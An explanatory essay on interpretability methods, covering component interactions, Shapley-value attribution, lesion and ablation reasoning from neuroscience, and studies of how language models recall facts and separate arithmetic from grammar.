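Whether two components interact can depend on the scale used to measure the model's output. Suppose a model has to choose between two answers. Component A adds 6 to the logit of the right answer, component B adds 4, and without them the two logits are equal. Measured in logits, their effects are additive. But the probability of the right answer is 50% with neither component, 98.2% with B alone, 99.8% with A alone and 99.995% with both. Removing only A lowers the probability by less than two percentage points, and removing only B lowers it by about a quarter of a point, while removing both lowers it by 50 points. On this scale the interaction is about +48 points, so the components look almost completely redundant.

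Both measurements are correct. Probabilities can't rise above 100%, so once one component has brought the probability close to that limit, the other can add little. But a claim that two components are redundant is incomplete without the score used. It should also include the ablation method, because zero ablation and mean ablation may do different amounts of damage.

Averaging over inputs can hide interactions altogether. For example, A and B might be redundant on half the inputs in a dataset and synergistic on the other half. Suppose that, on average, each alone scores 5, removing either lowers the score by 5, and removing both lowers it by 10. The average interaction is then zero, just as it would be if A and B each contributed 5 points independently on every input. A researcher who wants to decompose a function by context should therefore calculate interactions separately for each context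 before averaging.

### More than two components

With three components, the interactions between pairs may not account for the whole joint loss, so there has to be a further term for all three together. The general method is the Möbius decomposition. Write L(R) for the loss from removing a set R, and |R| for the number of components in it. The interaction of a set T is then

I(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |R|) × L(R), summed over every set R contained in T.

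For a single component this is just its own loss, and for a pair it is the interaction defined above. For three components it is

I(ABC) = L(ABC) − L(AB) − L(AC) − L(BC) + L(A) + L(B) + L(C).

By definition, the loss from removing any set of components equals the sum of the interaction terms for all its subsets, including the single components.

Suppose that any one of three components is enough for a full score of 10. Removing one or two of them leaves the score unchanged, and removing all three lowers it by 10. Measured as drops in score, every pairwise interaction is zero and the three-way interaction is +10, so a researcher who tested every pair would find no sign that the components did anything.

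Suppose instead that the function needs all three components. Removing any one, two or all three of them then lowers performance by 10. Each pairwise interaction is −10, but the three-way interaction is 10 − 30 + 30, which is again +10. Complete redundancy and complete synergy thus have the same three-way term and differ only in their lower-order terms. Reading a plus sign as redundancy and a minus sign as synergy therefore works only for pairs.

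The practical difficulty is the number of terms. Each set of components would need its own ablation experiment, and *n* components form 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets, or 1,023 for 10 components. The small version of GPT-2 has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and more than 10⁴³ sets in all. Even a complete list of terms would explain little. Kaufman and colleagues call a formula with 32 terms, for only five genes, "unintelligible and uninformative to the biologist".

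Researchers who want to know only how one component interacts with a particular group can avoid most of this work. They can measure the component's effect before and after removing the group. Gong and colleagues prove that the change equals the sum of all the component's interactions with members of the group, from pairs upwards. This takes only a few ablations, however large the group is, but it gives only the total, in which positive and negative interactions can cancel.

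It would also help if most of the terms were negligible. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, found this for the inputs of several models, rather than their components. They masked random combinations of words or image patches, recorded how the output changed, and fitted a decomposition closely related to the Möbius one. In a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, about 200 terms predicted the output as well as the much larger set they came from. Large interactions also tended to occur where smaller subsets of the same words or patches had large effects, and the researchers used this pattern to find the interactions with less computation. Such a search could easily miss a combination whose members have no average effect of their own.

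Butler and colleagues then applied the method to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a question-answering task. By accounting for interactions between heads, they could remove more of them than with a method that gave each head a separate weight. This suggests that the interactions are large enough to matter and regular enough to find, at least on that task.

### Dividing the score with the Shapley value

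Many researchers would rather have one number per component than a list of interactions. The best-known way to get one is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a way to divide a group's earnings among its members. Imagine restoring the components of a fully ablated network one at a time, in random order. A component's Shapley value is the amount by which its return raises the score, averaged over all possible orders:

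φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S that doesn't include component *i*. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S come before *i*. The second is what *i* adds to the score when the members of S are already in place.

With two components, there are only two orders. In the additive case, A adds 6 and B adds 4 in either order, so their Shapley values are 6 and 4. In the redundant case, the first component adds 10 and the second adds nothing, so each averages 5. In the synergistic case, the first adds nothing and the second adds 10, so each again averages 5.

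The appeal of the Shapley value is that no other rule meets all of these conditions:

- The shares add up to the full score (efficiency).
- Two components that would add the same amount to every set get equal shares (symmetry).
- A component that never changes the score gets nothing (the null-player condition).
- If a score is the sum of two other scores, a component's share of it is the sum of its shares of those two (additivity).

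Efficiency and symmetry are enough to produce the equal split in both the redundant and the synergistic case. Symmetry requires A and B to get the same share because they are interchangeable, and efficiency requires the shares to total 10. Any other method that meets these two conditions will also give equal shares in both cases, so its shares won't distinguish redundancy from synergy.

The interaction restores the difference. For two components,

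score with only A intact = A's share + half the interaction

loss from removing A = A's share − half the interaction.

A component's Shapley value is the loss from removing it alone plus an equal part of every interaction it belongs to, which is half of each pairwise interaction, a third of each three-way one, and so on. The calculation uses all the interactions, but the result doesn't show which ones they were. For example, A can have a share of 5 with an interaction of +10, in which case it can do everything alone and removing it has no effect, or the same share with an interaction of −10, in which case it can do nothing alone and removing it is fatal.

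Jansma (2025), in *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components*, makes the same complaint about Shapley values and proposes a decomposition that keeps the different contributions separate. It needs even more terms than the Möbius decomposition, because a pair of components may be redundant with a single one, as when either A and B together or C alone is enough. It has 4 terms for two variables, 18 for three and 166 for four. Jansma doubts that decompositions of more than five variables will be useful in practice, because they are so hard to interpret.

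### The mortar and the bricks

Some philosophers and biologists object that shares of this kind are meaningless when causes interact. *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006; first published in 1974) gives the example of two builders. If both lay bricks, we can measure their contributions to the wall by counting the bricks each has laid. But if one only prepares mortar for the other to use, comparing the amount of mortar with the amount of brick would be absurd. Lewontin, a geneticist, was mainly concerned with claims about how much of a person's height or intelligence is due to genes and how much to environment. He considered it impossible in principle to divide a single outcome between causes that interact.

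*Apportioning causal responsibility*, a 1988 essay (Sober, 2010), begins by asking whether a particle is accelerating more because of gravity or because of electricity. This question has an answer because one law gives the gravitational force that masses produce and another gives the electrical force that charges produce, so a physicist can calculate each force separately and compare them. No law gives the height that a plant's genes would produce without any environment, so there are no separate genetic and environmental quantities to compare.

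Transformers resemble both examples. Each head's direct contribution to a token's logit is like a force, since a researcher can calculate the contributions separately and add them up. But what a later head adds may depend on what an earlier head wrote, and then the two heads are more like the bricklayer and the mixer. The induction head makes the direct contribution to the logit of the copied token, but it relies on an earlier head's output, so it shouldn't get all the credit for that contribution.

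Scientists often respond to Lewontin's problem by asking how much of the *variation* in height across a population goes with variation in genes, rather than how much of one plant's height is due to its genes. The standard technique is the analysis of variance. Lewontin replies that the result describes only the population studied. Suppose that one strain of a plant does better in the cold and another does better in the heat, and that they do equally well on average over the full range of temperatures. In a population that lives mostly in cold places, the analysis will show a strong effect of genes and hardly any interaction between genes and temperature. Over the full range, it will show hardly any effect of genes and a strong interaction. The analysis shows how the causes work in general only if their effects are additive, meaning that the difference between the strains is the same at every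 temperature.

Lewontin also argues that scientists can't assume additivity just because it is simple, or because they found little interaction in one population. He cites data on the survival of fruit-fly larvae with different chromosomes at three temperatures. Many of the chromosomes changed rank from one temperature to another.

The same difficulty affects measures of how components share a function. Jansma gives the example of an OR gate, which outputs 1 if at least one of its two inputs is 1. When both inputs are usually 0, setting either one to 1 is usually enough to change the output, so control is mostly redundant. When both are usually 1, changing the output usually requires setting both to 0, so control is mostly synergistic. Jansma's measure classifies the same gate's control as 90% redundant and 10% synergistic if each input is 1 only 10% of the time, and as 10% redundant and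 90% synergistic if each is 1 for 90% of the time.

### Networks whose shares researchers measured anyway

The philosopher Northcott agrees with Lewontin that the analysis of variance is a poor measure of causal strength, but proposes a better one. In neuroscience, Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues introduced *multi-perturbation Shapley analysis* in *Fair attribution of functional contribution in artificial and biological networks* (2004). They disable many different combinations of elements, measure performance each time, and calculate each element's Shapley value from the results. They applied this method to a computer model of the circuit that controls swimming in the lamprey, an eel-like fish, and to experiments in which researchers temporarily disabled parts of cats' brains by cooling them.

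This answers a different question from the one Lewontin called absurd. The Shapley value of the mortar mixer is the average amount the mixer adds across all possible teams, including a team of one. It is well defined as long as every team's output is. Nobody can measure a plant's growth with genes and no environment, but a researcher can ablate any set of components in an artificial network and record the score. The equal split between mixer and bricklayer still comes from a rule for dividing credit fairly, not from a discovery about the wall. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, introduce the method with the example of dividing an office energy bill. People want a fair division in that case, but it's less obvious why a scientist should want one.

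In practice, the method has been most useful for identifying components to study more closely. Fakhar and Hilgetag evolved a small network to play the arcade game Space Invaders. It received 12 numbers describing the screen and chose among six actions. It scored 337 on average, against 148 for random play. They then silenced its neurons and cut its connections, first one at a time and then in many combinations, using 1,000 random orders to estimate the Shapley values.

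Silencing one neuron along with all 11 of its connections did almost no harm, but cutting just one of those connections, a loop through which the neuron inhibited itself, did more damage than any other single cut. The Shapley analysis ranked this neuron as the most important neuron and its loop as the most important connection. It also gave a large negative share to a connection from one of the inputs to the same neuron, although cutting that connection alone made little difference.

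This neuron represented the action of doing nothing. The input connection excited it and the loop inhibited it. Cutting only the loop made the neuron overpower the others, and the player froze. Cutting both left nothing to excite the neuron, so inhibition was no longer necessary and the player performed well again.

In round numbers, suppose the network scores 10 when intact, 0 without the loop, 10 without the input connection and 10 without either. The interaction is 0 − 10 − 0, or −10, exactly as for A and B in the synergistic case. But the Shapley values are +5 for the loop and −5 for the input connection, instead of 5 and 5. (They sum to zero because removing both leaves the score unchanged.) So a researcher can't identify the arrangement from the interaction alone either, and needs the shares as well. The negative share means that the connection lowers the score on average over all the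 combinations of cuts, not that the intact network would play better without it.

Kaufman and colleagues found a similar element in a living animal. They reanalysed experiments in which biologists destroyed pairs of sensory neurons in the roundworm *C. elegans* with a laser, then tested how well the worms moved towards various chemicals. One pair, called ASE, had the largest share for all four chemicals in the analysis. The shares of the other pairs varied from one chemical to another, and the shares for serotonin were more even. Another pair, ASH, had a negative share, meaning that worms without it were on average better at reaching the chemicals. Other experiments had linked ASH to avoiding toxic substances. A pair of neurons can thus be useful for one function and have a negative share in another.

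These shares are partly estimates, because the biologists had tested 31 of the 256 possible combinations of eight pairs and Kaufman and colleagues predicted the rest with a statistical model. In cross-validation, the model explained between 65% and 80% of the variation in the results. Such predictions are most doubtful where an untested combination has an unexpected effect, which is also where interactions matter most.

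The researchers' study of yeast is a good example of what interactions can add to shares. They examined five genes that help yeast cells survive ultraviolet light, using 21 of the 32 possible combinations of deleted genes and predicting the others. They then discarded the minor terms from the resulting formula, which left this one:

survival = RAD18 × (0.26 REV3 + 0.17 RAD24 + 0.12 ELG1 + 0.20 REV3 × RAD24 + 0.15 REV3 × ELG1 + 0.10 RAD24 × ELG1)

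Each gene counts as 1 if it is intact and 0 if it has been deleted. The formula omits the fifth gene, CTF18, because its small effect is spread over many minor terms. Every term is multiplied by RAD18, so the predicted survival is zero without it. Yet RAD18's Shapley value under this formula is only 42.5% of the total, because Shapley values divide the credit for each term among all the genes in it. That percentage greatly understates how much of the function depends on RAD18.

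The formula also led to a new hypothesis that a ranking of the genes could not have produced. REV3 encodes an enzyme that copies damaged DNA, and the products of RAD24 and ELG1 were thought to help load such enzymes onto the DNA. But the formula has terms for RAD24 and ELG1 that don't include REV3, so these two genes must do something useful even without it. Kaufman and colleagues inferred that there was probably another copying enzyme, and named a candidate.

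Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) scaled up this approach, applying multi-perturbation Shapley analysis to models ranging from small multilayer perceptrons to Mixtral-8×7B, a language model with tens of billions of parameters. They calculate each unit's contribution to every part of the output, such as each pixel or logit, rather than to a single score. A unit that raises some logits and lowers others therefore no longer appears to do nothing. But each contribution is still an average over combinations of other units, so a redundant pair and a synergistic pair can look alike.

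### What a share tells a researcher

A partial attribution such as "head A contributes half of this function" is meaningful only relative to a score, a method of ablation, a set of inputs and a list of components. Changing the list alone can change a component's share. Suppose A and B are synergistic, each with a share of 5, and B turns out to consist of two heads, both essential. Counting these heads separately gives three interchangeable components with a share of 3⅓ each, so A's share falls although nothing in the network has changed.

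Even with all of this specified, a share doesn't predict the effect of removing the component. In the two-component example, removing a component with a share of 5 causes a loss of 5 only if the interaction is zero. The interaction is more useful than the shares for deciding how to disable a harmful behaviour, because someone would need to remove both components if they were redundant, but only one if they were synergistic.

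A share also doesn't describe what the component does, as Fakhar and Hilgetag acknowledge. They used the Shapley values to decide where to look, but they had to examine the activity of individual neurons during play before they could explain that the loop mattered because it stopped the player from freezing.

For the same reason, Lewontin's argument supports holism less than holists might hope. Nobody can say what fraction of the wall is due to the person who mixed the mortar, but it's easy to say what that person did. The two heads of the induction circuit likewise have different jobs, even if there is no fact about how much of the copying each is responsible for. Showing that a function has no meaningful shares rules out one kind of partial attribution, but the parts may still have distinct roles.

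## What damage to one part reveals about its function

If losing part X of a brain or neural network destroys behaviour B, it does not follow that X performs B. If losing X changes nothing, X may still play a part in B. Neurologists studying what people could no longer do after a brain injury were often tempted to draw both mistaken conclusions, long before anyone ablated an attention head.

### When removing a part destroys a behaviour

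In *Gadgets and understanding the brain*, an interview recorded in 2006, the British psychologist Richard Gregory illustrates the problem with a radio. If removing a part makes the radio howl, it doesn't follow that the part was a howl suppressor. The radio without the part is a different system, and the remaining parts may all work differently in it. Gregory thought many neurologists made this mistake by assuming that an injured area had been preventing the symptom. He accepted that, very broadly, vision is in one place and memory in another, but he didn't think we could learn what an area does by removing it.

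Sometimes the removed part was a suppressor, like the inhibitory loop in Fakhar and Hilgetag's Space Invaders network, but removing it isn't enough to show this.

If damaging a component makes a behaviour disappear, that component doesn't necessarily perform the behaviour. Cutting a radio's power cable stops the music, but the cable doesn't select the station. In a language model, ablating a component might stop the model from naming a capital city because the component supplies the name, because a later component needs its output to find the country in the prompt, or because later layers can't work normally on the altered inputs.

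The experiment does establish that X is necessary for B on these inputs, with this method of ablation and no other changes to the network. *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy* makes the point in terms of the damage, which is sufficient to cause the deficit but may not be necessary, since damage elsewhere could cause it too.

The experiment also doesn't show that X is sufficient for B. *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses* gives an example from brain surgery. Before removing a tumour, surgeons may stimulate a site on the cortex to see whether this causes a symptom. If it does, they can avoid cutting there. But sparing that site won't protect the patient if they remove another site that the same function needs.

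A function may depend on a part only temporarily. Hu and colleagues cite experiments on zebra finches in which suddenly silencing one brain region disrupted singing at once, but birds with permanent damage to that region recovered their song. The sudden silencing had disturbed downstream circuits. An ordinary ablation in a neural network is more like the sudden silencing, because researchers test the network immediately, without retraining it.

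### When removing a part changes nothing

A component can be doing a job even if removing it has no effect, because another component may be able to take over. Hu and colleagues describe an example from a motor area on both sides of the mouse brain, where activity during a delay predicts the animal's next movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, the normal pattern of activity quickly returned, but when they silenced both, it hadn't returned by the end of the delay. Either side could maintain the pattern and restore it in the other. Parts of a language model can also compensate when another part is ablated, even within a single forward pass.

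A test that damages a component may miss its contribution to a behavior. The component may matter only on inputs the researcher didn't try, or the score may be so close to its maximum that a real loss hardly changes it. So if the behavior doesn't change, the test shows that it can occur without the component on the inputs tested, but not that the intact network makes no use of the component.

The American psychologist Karl Lashley drew much stronger conclusions from lesions whose location seemed to make no difference. *Analysis and/or Interpretation in Neurophysiology?* describes an experiment in which he tried to find which parts of the cortex stored a memory. After 19 rats had learned the way out of a maze, he injured between 14% and 50% of their cortex. He concluded that the function must be spread across the whole brain.

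Liggieri (2026), in *The Influence of “Background Theories”*, describes the two principles that Lashley developed in a 1929 book. According to *equipotentiality*, any area of the cortex can serve learning and memory as well as any other. According to *mass action*, the effect of an injury on learning some habits depends on how much cortex is damaged, not where. Lashley inferred that the rate of learning depends on the total mass of tissue and not on the properties of individual cells. According to *Roger Sperry, the maverick brain scientist who was haunted by psyche*, he even speculated that behaviour might change very little if someone could slice off the cortex and turn it through 180 degrees, so that the severed fibres reconnected at random.

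Lashley's lesions don't justify conclusions this strong. A rat may find its way through a maze by sight, smell, touch and the feel of its own movements. If a different area handled each of these, a lesion almost anywhere would deprive the rat of some cues, and a larger lesion would deprive it of more. The size of the injury would then matter more than its position, and the areas would look interchangeable even though each did something different. Lesions as large as Lashley's could also damage several areas at once. His results are good evidence against the memory being stored in one small area, but they are compatible with a division of labour among many areas.

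Later neuroscientists kept the part of Lashley's view that the evidence supported. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* credits his experiments with supporting the idea that memory depends on connected circuits acting together rather than on a single point. But researchers now also look for the particular cells involved, and *The Emergent Engram* describes work in which they claim to "capture" the cells that were active while an animal learned something. If a memory depends on a particular set of cells, even widely scattered ones, then the effect of damage depends on which cells are lost as well as how much tissue.

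### Lesions in a microprocessor

Nobody has a complete account of the brain to check conclusions like Lashley's against. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore tried the methods of neuroscience on a system engineers already understand. They chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an early Atari games console. They had an exact simulation of its 3,510 transistors that could run real games.

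Jonas and Kording removed one transistor at a time and checked whether the processor could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect on any of the games, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three. Removing any of the other 385 stopped one or two of the games. Some of these removals stopped only Donkey Kong, for example, so a researcher who inferred function from damage might wrongly conclude that those transistors were specific to that game.

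No transistor is specific to Donkey Kong. Each transistor helps to carry out some simple operation, such as adding two binary digits, and programs differ in which operations they need. A transistor that only Donkey Kong needs among these three games might be essential to many other games. Some of the 1,565 transistors that seemed to do nothing may help to carry out operations that none of the three games needed during the test.

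These misleading results are not evidence for holism, because the chip clearly decomposes into parts. It has an instruction decoder, registers that store numbers, and an arithmetic unit. The arithmetic unit contains adders built from logic gates, which are built from transistors. The lesions did not reveal this structure. When ablations of a neural network give confusing results, the network may likewise have a division of labour that the experiment could not detect.

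Jonas and Kording suggest that the lesions might have been more informative if the researchers could have isolated one function, for instance by making the chip repeat the same mathematical operation. A whole game involves so many operations that its failure doesn't show which one is missing. But they doubt that locating a function would be enough to understand it, even with larger parts. Removing the console's graphics chip might show roughly what the chip was for, but not how it worked.

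### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists reason more carefully from damage by comparing patients with opposite impairments. If one patient can no longer do task A but still does task B well, the tasks may depend on different mechanisms, or A may just be harder and so be impaired first by any injury. If a second patient can do A but not B, difficulty alone can't explain both cases. Neuropsychologists call this pair of cases a *double dissociation* and have traditionally concluded from it that the brain has separate modules for the two tasks.

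Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation without Modularity*, showed that a network can produce this pattern without such modules. *Commentary on Thomas* explains that Plaut trained a network to map the spelling of words to their meanings. Its feed-forward connections led from spelling towards meaning, and its recurrent connections fed activity back so that the network could settle on a meaning. Concrete words had more semantic features than abstract words, so they made better use of the recurrent connections and depended less on the feed-forward ones.

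Damage to the feed-forward connections harmed performance on abstract words more, and damage to the recurrent connections harmed performance on concrete words more. A neuropsychologist using traditional reasoning would have inferred one module for abstract words and another for concrete words, but the network used both sets of connections for both kinds of word. Random damage to a single set of connections could also produce either deficit.

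Chance alone may produce apparent double dissociations. Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, built a network with only one route and one mechanism and still found them. They explain these as the tails of a bell curve. If researchers damage many networks at random, a few will do unusually badly on one task and a few on the other. Anyone who compares only these extreme cases will see two separate deficits.

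Bechtel accepts that a double dissociation doesn't by itself prove that two processes have completely separate pathways. He also takes seriously the worry that the search for pure cases, in which one ability is lost and the other is untouched, might never end. But he objects that critics often treat fully isolated pathways as the only alternative to holism. He argues that networks without separate modules can produce the same effects because their parts do different work, and so cause different deficits when damaged.

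This describes Plaut's network well. Its feed-forward and recurrent connections had different jobs, although the jobs didn't correspond to "abstract words" and "concrete words". Bechtel's reply is much less convincing for dissociations that arise by chance, because those don't require any division of labour. With an artificial network, researchers can distinguish the two cases by repeating the damage many times. If damage to one set of connections harms abstract words more on average, and damage to the other set harms concrete words more, the sets probably contribute differently. If the direction of the deficit doesn't depend on which set they damage, there is no reason to think so.

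Chater concludes that researchers have to judge each piece of evidence from damage on its merits and alongside other evidence. Double dissociation is a useful clue, but there is no general rule for inferring the structure of the mind from it.

### Arithmetic and grammar in language models

Language and arithmetic seem to dissociate in people. In 2005, Varley and colleagues reported that patients with severe grammatical difficulties could still do arithmetic, including nested expressions. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, looked for a similar separation in five language models with up to 8 billion parameters. They used ten tasks, with 500 pairs of inputs for each.

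The two inputs in a pair have different correct answers. In the verb-agreement task, for example, "The keys on the cabinet" should continue with "are", and "The key on the cabinet" with "is". Kisako and colleagues estimated how much each connection between components contributed to the difference, and kept the top 2.5% as the circuit for the task. They then ran the model on the original input while replacing the signals on all other connections with those from the altered input.

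The result is a score for *faithfulness*, or how closely the circuit reproduces the behaviour of the full model. A score of 1 means that the circuit preserves the model's normal preference for the right answer, and 0 means that the model does no better than it does on the altered input. Scores can fall outside this range. By running one task with the circuit for another, the researchers could test whether the tasks rely on the same connections. These are some of the scores for Qwen3-8B:

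| Circuit found for | Score on arithmetic | Score on verb agreement | Score on pronoun agreement | Score on naming a category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.60 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Verb agreement | 0.24 | 1.13 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Pronoun agreement | 0.23 | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0.53 |
| Naming a category | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.94 |

The arithmetic circuit is almost useless for the three language tasks. The separation is weaker in the other direction, where the verb-agreement circuit scores 0.24 on arithmetic, 40% of the arithmetic circuit's score. The pattern also differs between models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the arithmetic circuit scores 0.25 on verb agreement, still far below the verb-agreement circuit's 1.60.

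Vocabulary doesn't explain the separation between arithmetic and language. The circuit for arithmetic in numerals scored 0.53 on the same kind of problem written in words, close to the 0.57 of the circuit found for that version. When the model only had to spell out an expression, not calculate the answer, the numeral circuit scored 0.40, against 0.98 for the spelling circuit. The spelling circuit, however, scored a fairly high 0.48 on arithmetic. Kisako and colleagues suspect that a fixed 2.5% of connections includes some that spelling doesn't need. When they instead used the smallest circuit that scored above 0.85 on its own task, the spelling circuits transferred less well, and the broad separation remained.

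Kisako and colleagues conclude that the models process arithmetic and language largely separately. The scores support this better for arithmetic than for language, which doesn't look like a single unit. The circuit for naming a category (such as completing "roses, and other" with "flowers") scores only 0.07 on verb agreement. The arithmetic circuit scores almost as high on that task, and the category circuit itself scores higher on arithmetic, at 0.29.

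The researchers tested circuits by keeping them rather than removing them, so this also isn't a double dissociation in the traditional sense. They measured whether a circuit is sufficient for a task when the rest of the network carries misleading signals. The score of −0.01 shows that the arithmetic circuit can't produce verb agreement by itself, but not that verb agreement would survive without it. The circuit might contain a few connections that both tasks need. Kisako and colleagues similarly warn that circuits with few connections in common may still depend on the same important ones.

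One result suggests that the models don't calculate as people are taught to. To work out 6 + 2 × 5, a person has to recognise that the multiplication comes first. The researchers made recognising this a separate task, but the circuit for that task scored only 0.24 on arithmetic. They suggest that the models may compute several terms at once or combine many rules of thumb.

### What exact access to a network changes

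Defenders of interpretability can reply that researchers have much better access to artificial networks than neurologists have to brains. Researchers can read any activation, change one component without altering its neighbours, repeat the experiment on the same input, and then restore the network exactly.

Ablating components of an artificial neural network avoids some serious sources of error in studies of brain injury. Natural injuries tend to damage certain regions together, as strokes do, for instance, because they depend on the layout of blood vessels. Mah, Husain and colleagues (2014), in *Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped*, found that the standard way of mapping deficits to brain regions puts functions in the wrong places because of such correlations. An experimenter who chooses which components to ablate doesn't have this problem. The network also doesn't slowly reorganise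 itself after an ablation, as a brain may, because its parameters stay fixed unless someone retrains it.

Exact access also helps researchers trace indirect effects. *Computational Neuropsychology and Bayesian Inference* notes that damage to one brain region can cause a deficit by affecting a distant one. In an artificial network, a researcher can ablate component X and then give a later component, Y, the activation it had before the ablation. If the behaviour returns, Y was probably carrying the effect of X. Someone could test Gregory's radio the same way, by removing the part, giving the next part its usual signal and checking whether the howling stops.

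Other errors remain, including those caused by abnormal inputs after an ablation and by untested combinations of components. Hu and colleagues point out that patching results can also vary with how researchers alter the input and which score they use. Even with exact access, researchers must still decide which behaviour to study. Jonas and Kording could observe every wire and transistor in their simulation, but they learned little from their lesions about how the chip worked.

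Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers state what operation they think a component performs, then predict which later quantities an intervention should change and which it should leave alone. Jonas and Kording describe a more demanding standard, understanding a part's inputs, outputs and operation well enough to replace it with an artificial substitute. The researcher who built the curve-detecting circuit by hand came close to meeting this standard, and Olsson and colleagues did something similar for half of the induction circuit. An ablation result fits many accounts of what a component does, but a substitute based on a wrong account should fail on at least some inputs.

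## Functions built by adding many small contributions

A transformer adds up the outputs of its components, so a correct answer can come from many components that each favour it slightly. Ablating any one of them may have almost no detectable effect. To explain such a function mechanistically, researchers have to identify the separate contributions and show why they add up to the correct answer.

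If Hendrycks and Hiscott's compression argument applies to functions built by adding many small contributions, no explanation of these functions will be short enough to be useful. Researchers have in effect tested this by studying how language models recall facts and do arithmetic, and how small networks do modular addition.

### Recalling that the Colosseum is in Italy

In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) studied how language models complete prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They wrote 106 prompts about ten relations, including the country a landmark is in, the sport an athlete plays and the capital of a country. They mainly used the open model Pythia-2.8b and found similar mechanisms in several other models.

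They split each token's logit into contributions from the components, then split each attention head's contribution between the subject of the prompt ("The Colosseum") and the relation ("is in the country of"). They found four mechanisms, all of which act at the last token of the prompt:

- *Subject heads* take their contribution almost entirely from the subject, and promote facts about it whether or not the prompt asks for them. One still promotes "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of".
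- *Relation heads* take theirs almost entirely from the relation. If the prompt asks for a country, they promote many countries, and changing the landmark makes little difference.
- *Mixed heads* do both.
- *MLP layers* also promote many answers of the right type. After "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", the two tokens they promote most are "Niger" and "Burk", the beginning of Burkina Faso.

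Two of the mixed heads make these contributions to the logits of "Italy" and "Rome" on the Colosseum prompt:

| | Italy | Rome |
|---|---|---|
| Head 22 in layer 23 | 1.257 | 0.938 |
| Head 8 in layer 26 | 1.072 | 1.206 |
| Sum | 2.329 | 2.144 |

By itself, the head in layer 26 would rank Rome above the correct answer, Italy. Nearly all of its contribution comes from "The Colosseum", which is in Rome. The head in layer 23 mostly promotes countries, languages and nationalities, and it increases Italy's lead over Rome by enough to reverse the order. The whole model ranks Italy first, Albania second and Rome third. This ranking makes sense if the model adds facts about the subject to a list of countries, since Albania is on the list despite having nothing to do with the Colosseum, and Rome is a fact about the Colosseum but not a country.

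Contributions that add up can produce a function that none of the contributors performs alone. Chughtai and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary network that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. One part adds 1 to the logit of "yes" if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and the logit of "no" is always 1.5. The network accepts 12, whose "yes" logit is 2, and rejects 8, whose "yes" logit is only 1. If a researcher ablates either part, the network wrongly rejects 12. The two parts are therefore additive when the score is the logit, but synergistic when the score is whether the network accepts multiples of 6.

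All four mechanisms in the real model make a sizeable contribution. Across the dataset, subject heads supplied 18% of the correct answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP layers 30%. These shares exclude several components that lowered the logit. The researchers also removed each mechanism's direct contribution to the logits without changing what later layers received, so that other components couldn't compensate. They measured the effect on the loss, which rises as the probability of the right answer falls. For prompts about landmarks and countries, the loss rose by 207% without the MLP layers' direct contribution and by 710% without that of the relation heads. Some effects were much smaller. For example, removing the relation heads' direct contribution raised the loss by only 11% on prompts about the main nutrient in a food.

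Chughtai and colleagues conclude that each mechanism is insufficient alone. Their removal experiments can't establish this, because they test whether a mechanism is necessary. Splitting the logits by component gives better evidence. Relation heads and MLP layers promote many countries without favouring Italy, so they can't pick out the right answer. Some subject heads do rank Italy first for the Colosseum, which is enough to supply the right answer here, but they can't answer questions in general because they would also promote Italy if the prompt asked for something else.

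The researchers admit that the boundaries between the four categories are somewhat arbitrary. For example, they counted a head as a subject head if more than ten times as much of its contribution came from the subject as from the relation. The heads' roles were also less distinct in a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, where heads depended more on one another. One relation head in that model promoted basketball for Michael Jordan and soccer for David Beckham while attending only to the relation. The researchers suspected that earlier heads had copied facts about the athlete to the relation's tokens. When they blocked attention from the relation to the subject, the head promoted much the same sports for every athlete.

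### Looking up a fact neuron by neuron

Subject heads can promote Italy only if earlier layers have added that information to the stream at "Colosseum". Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to explain this earlier step neuron by neuron in *Fact Finding*, a series of posts from Google DeepMind. They studied how Pythia-2.8b retrieves the sports of 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. They narrowed the step down to five MLP layers, with about 50,000 neurons in total. The input to these layers was the sum of one vector for the athlete's first name and another for the surname. A simple classifier could identify the sport from their output with 86% accuracy on a filtered set of names.

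For this task, the layers have to respond to the combination of first name and surname, a form of synergy between the two inputs, because adding up evidence from each name separately isn't enough. If the sum leads to "basketball" for both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, it must also favour basketball for at least one of Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan.

The researchers first considered the simplest way a network could do this with shared neurons. Each neuron might recognise certain full names in a single step and then output everything the model has stored about those people. This hypothesis made three predictions, and Google DeepMind's tests contradicted all of them:

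- The five layers should work in parallel, so cutting the connections between them should do little harm. In fact it clearly reduced performance.
- The same neurons should matter for every fact about a person. The researchers ablated neurons one at a time and measured the effect on nine facts about Michael Jordan. The neurons that mattered for one fact were mostly not the ones that mattered for another. The only moderate correlation was between the year he entered the NBA draft and the year of one of his Olympic appearances, perhaps because both answers are years.
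- The neurons that feed the sport to later heads should themselves detect the combination of names.

To test the third prediction, the researchers calculated how much more strongly a neuron responds to a full name than its responses to the separate names would suggest:

excess = f(Michael Jordan) − f(Michael Smith) − f(Keith Jordan) + f(Keith Smith)

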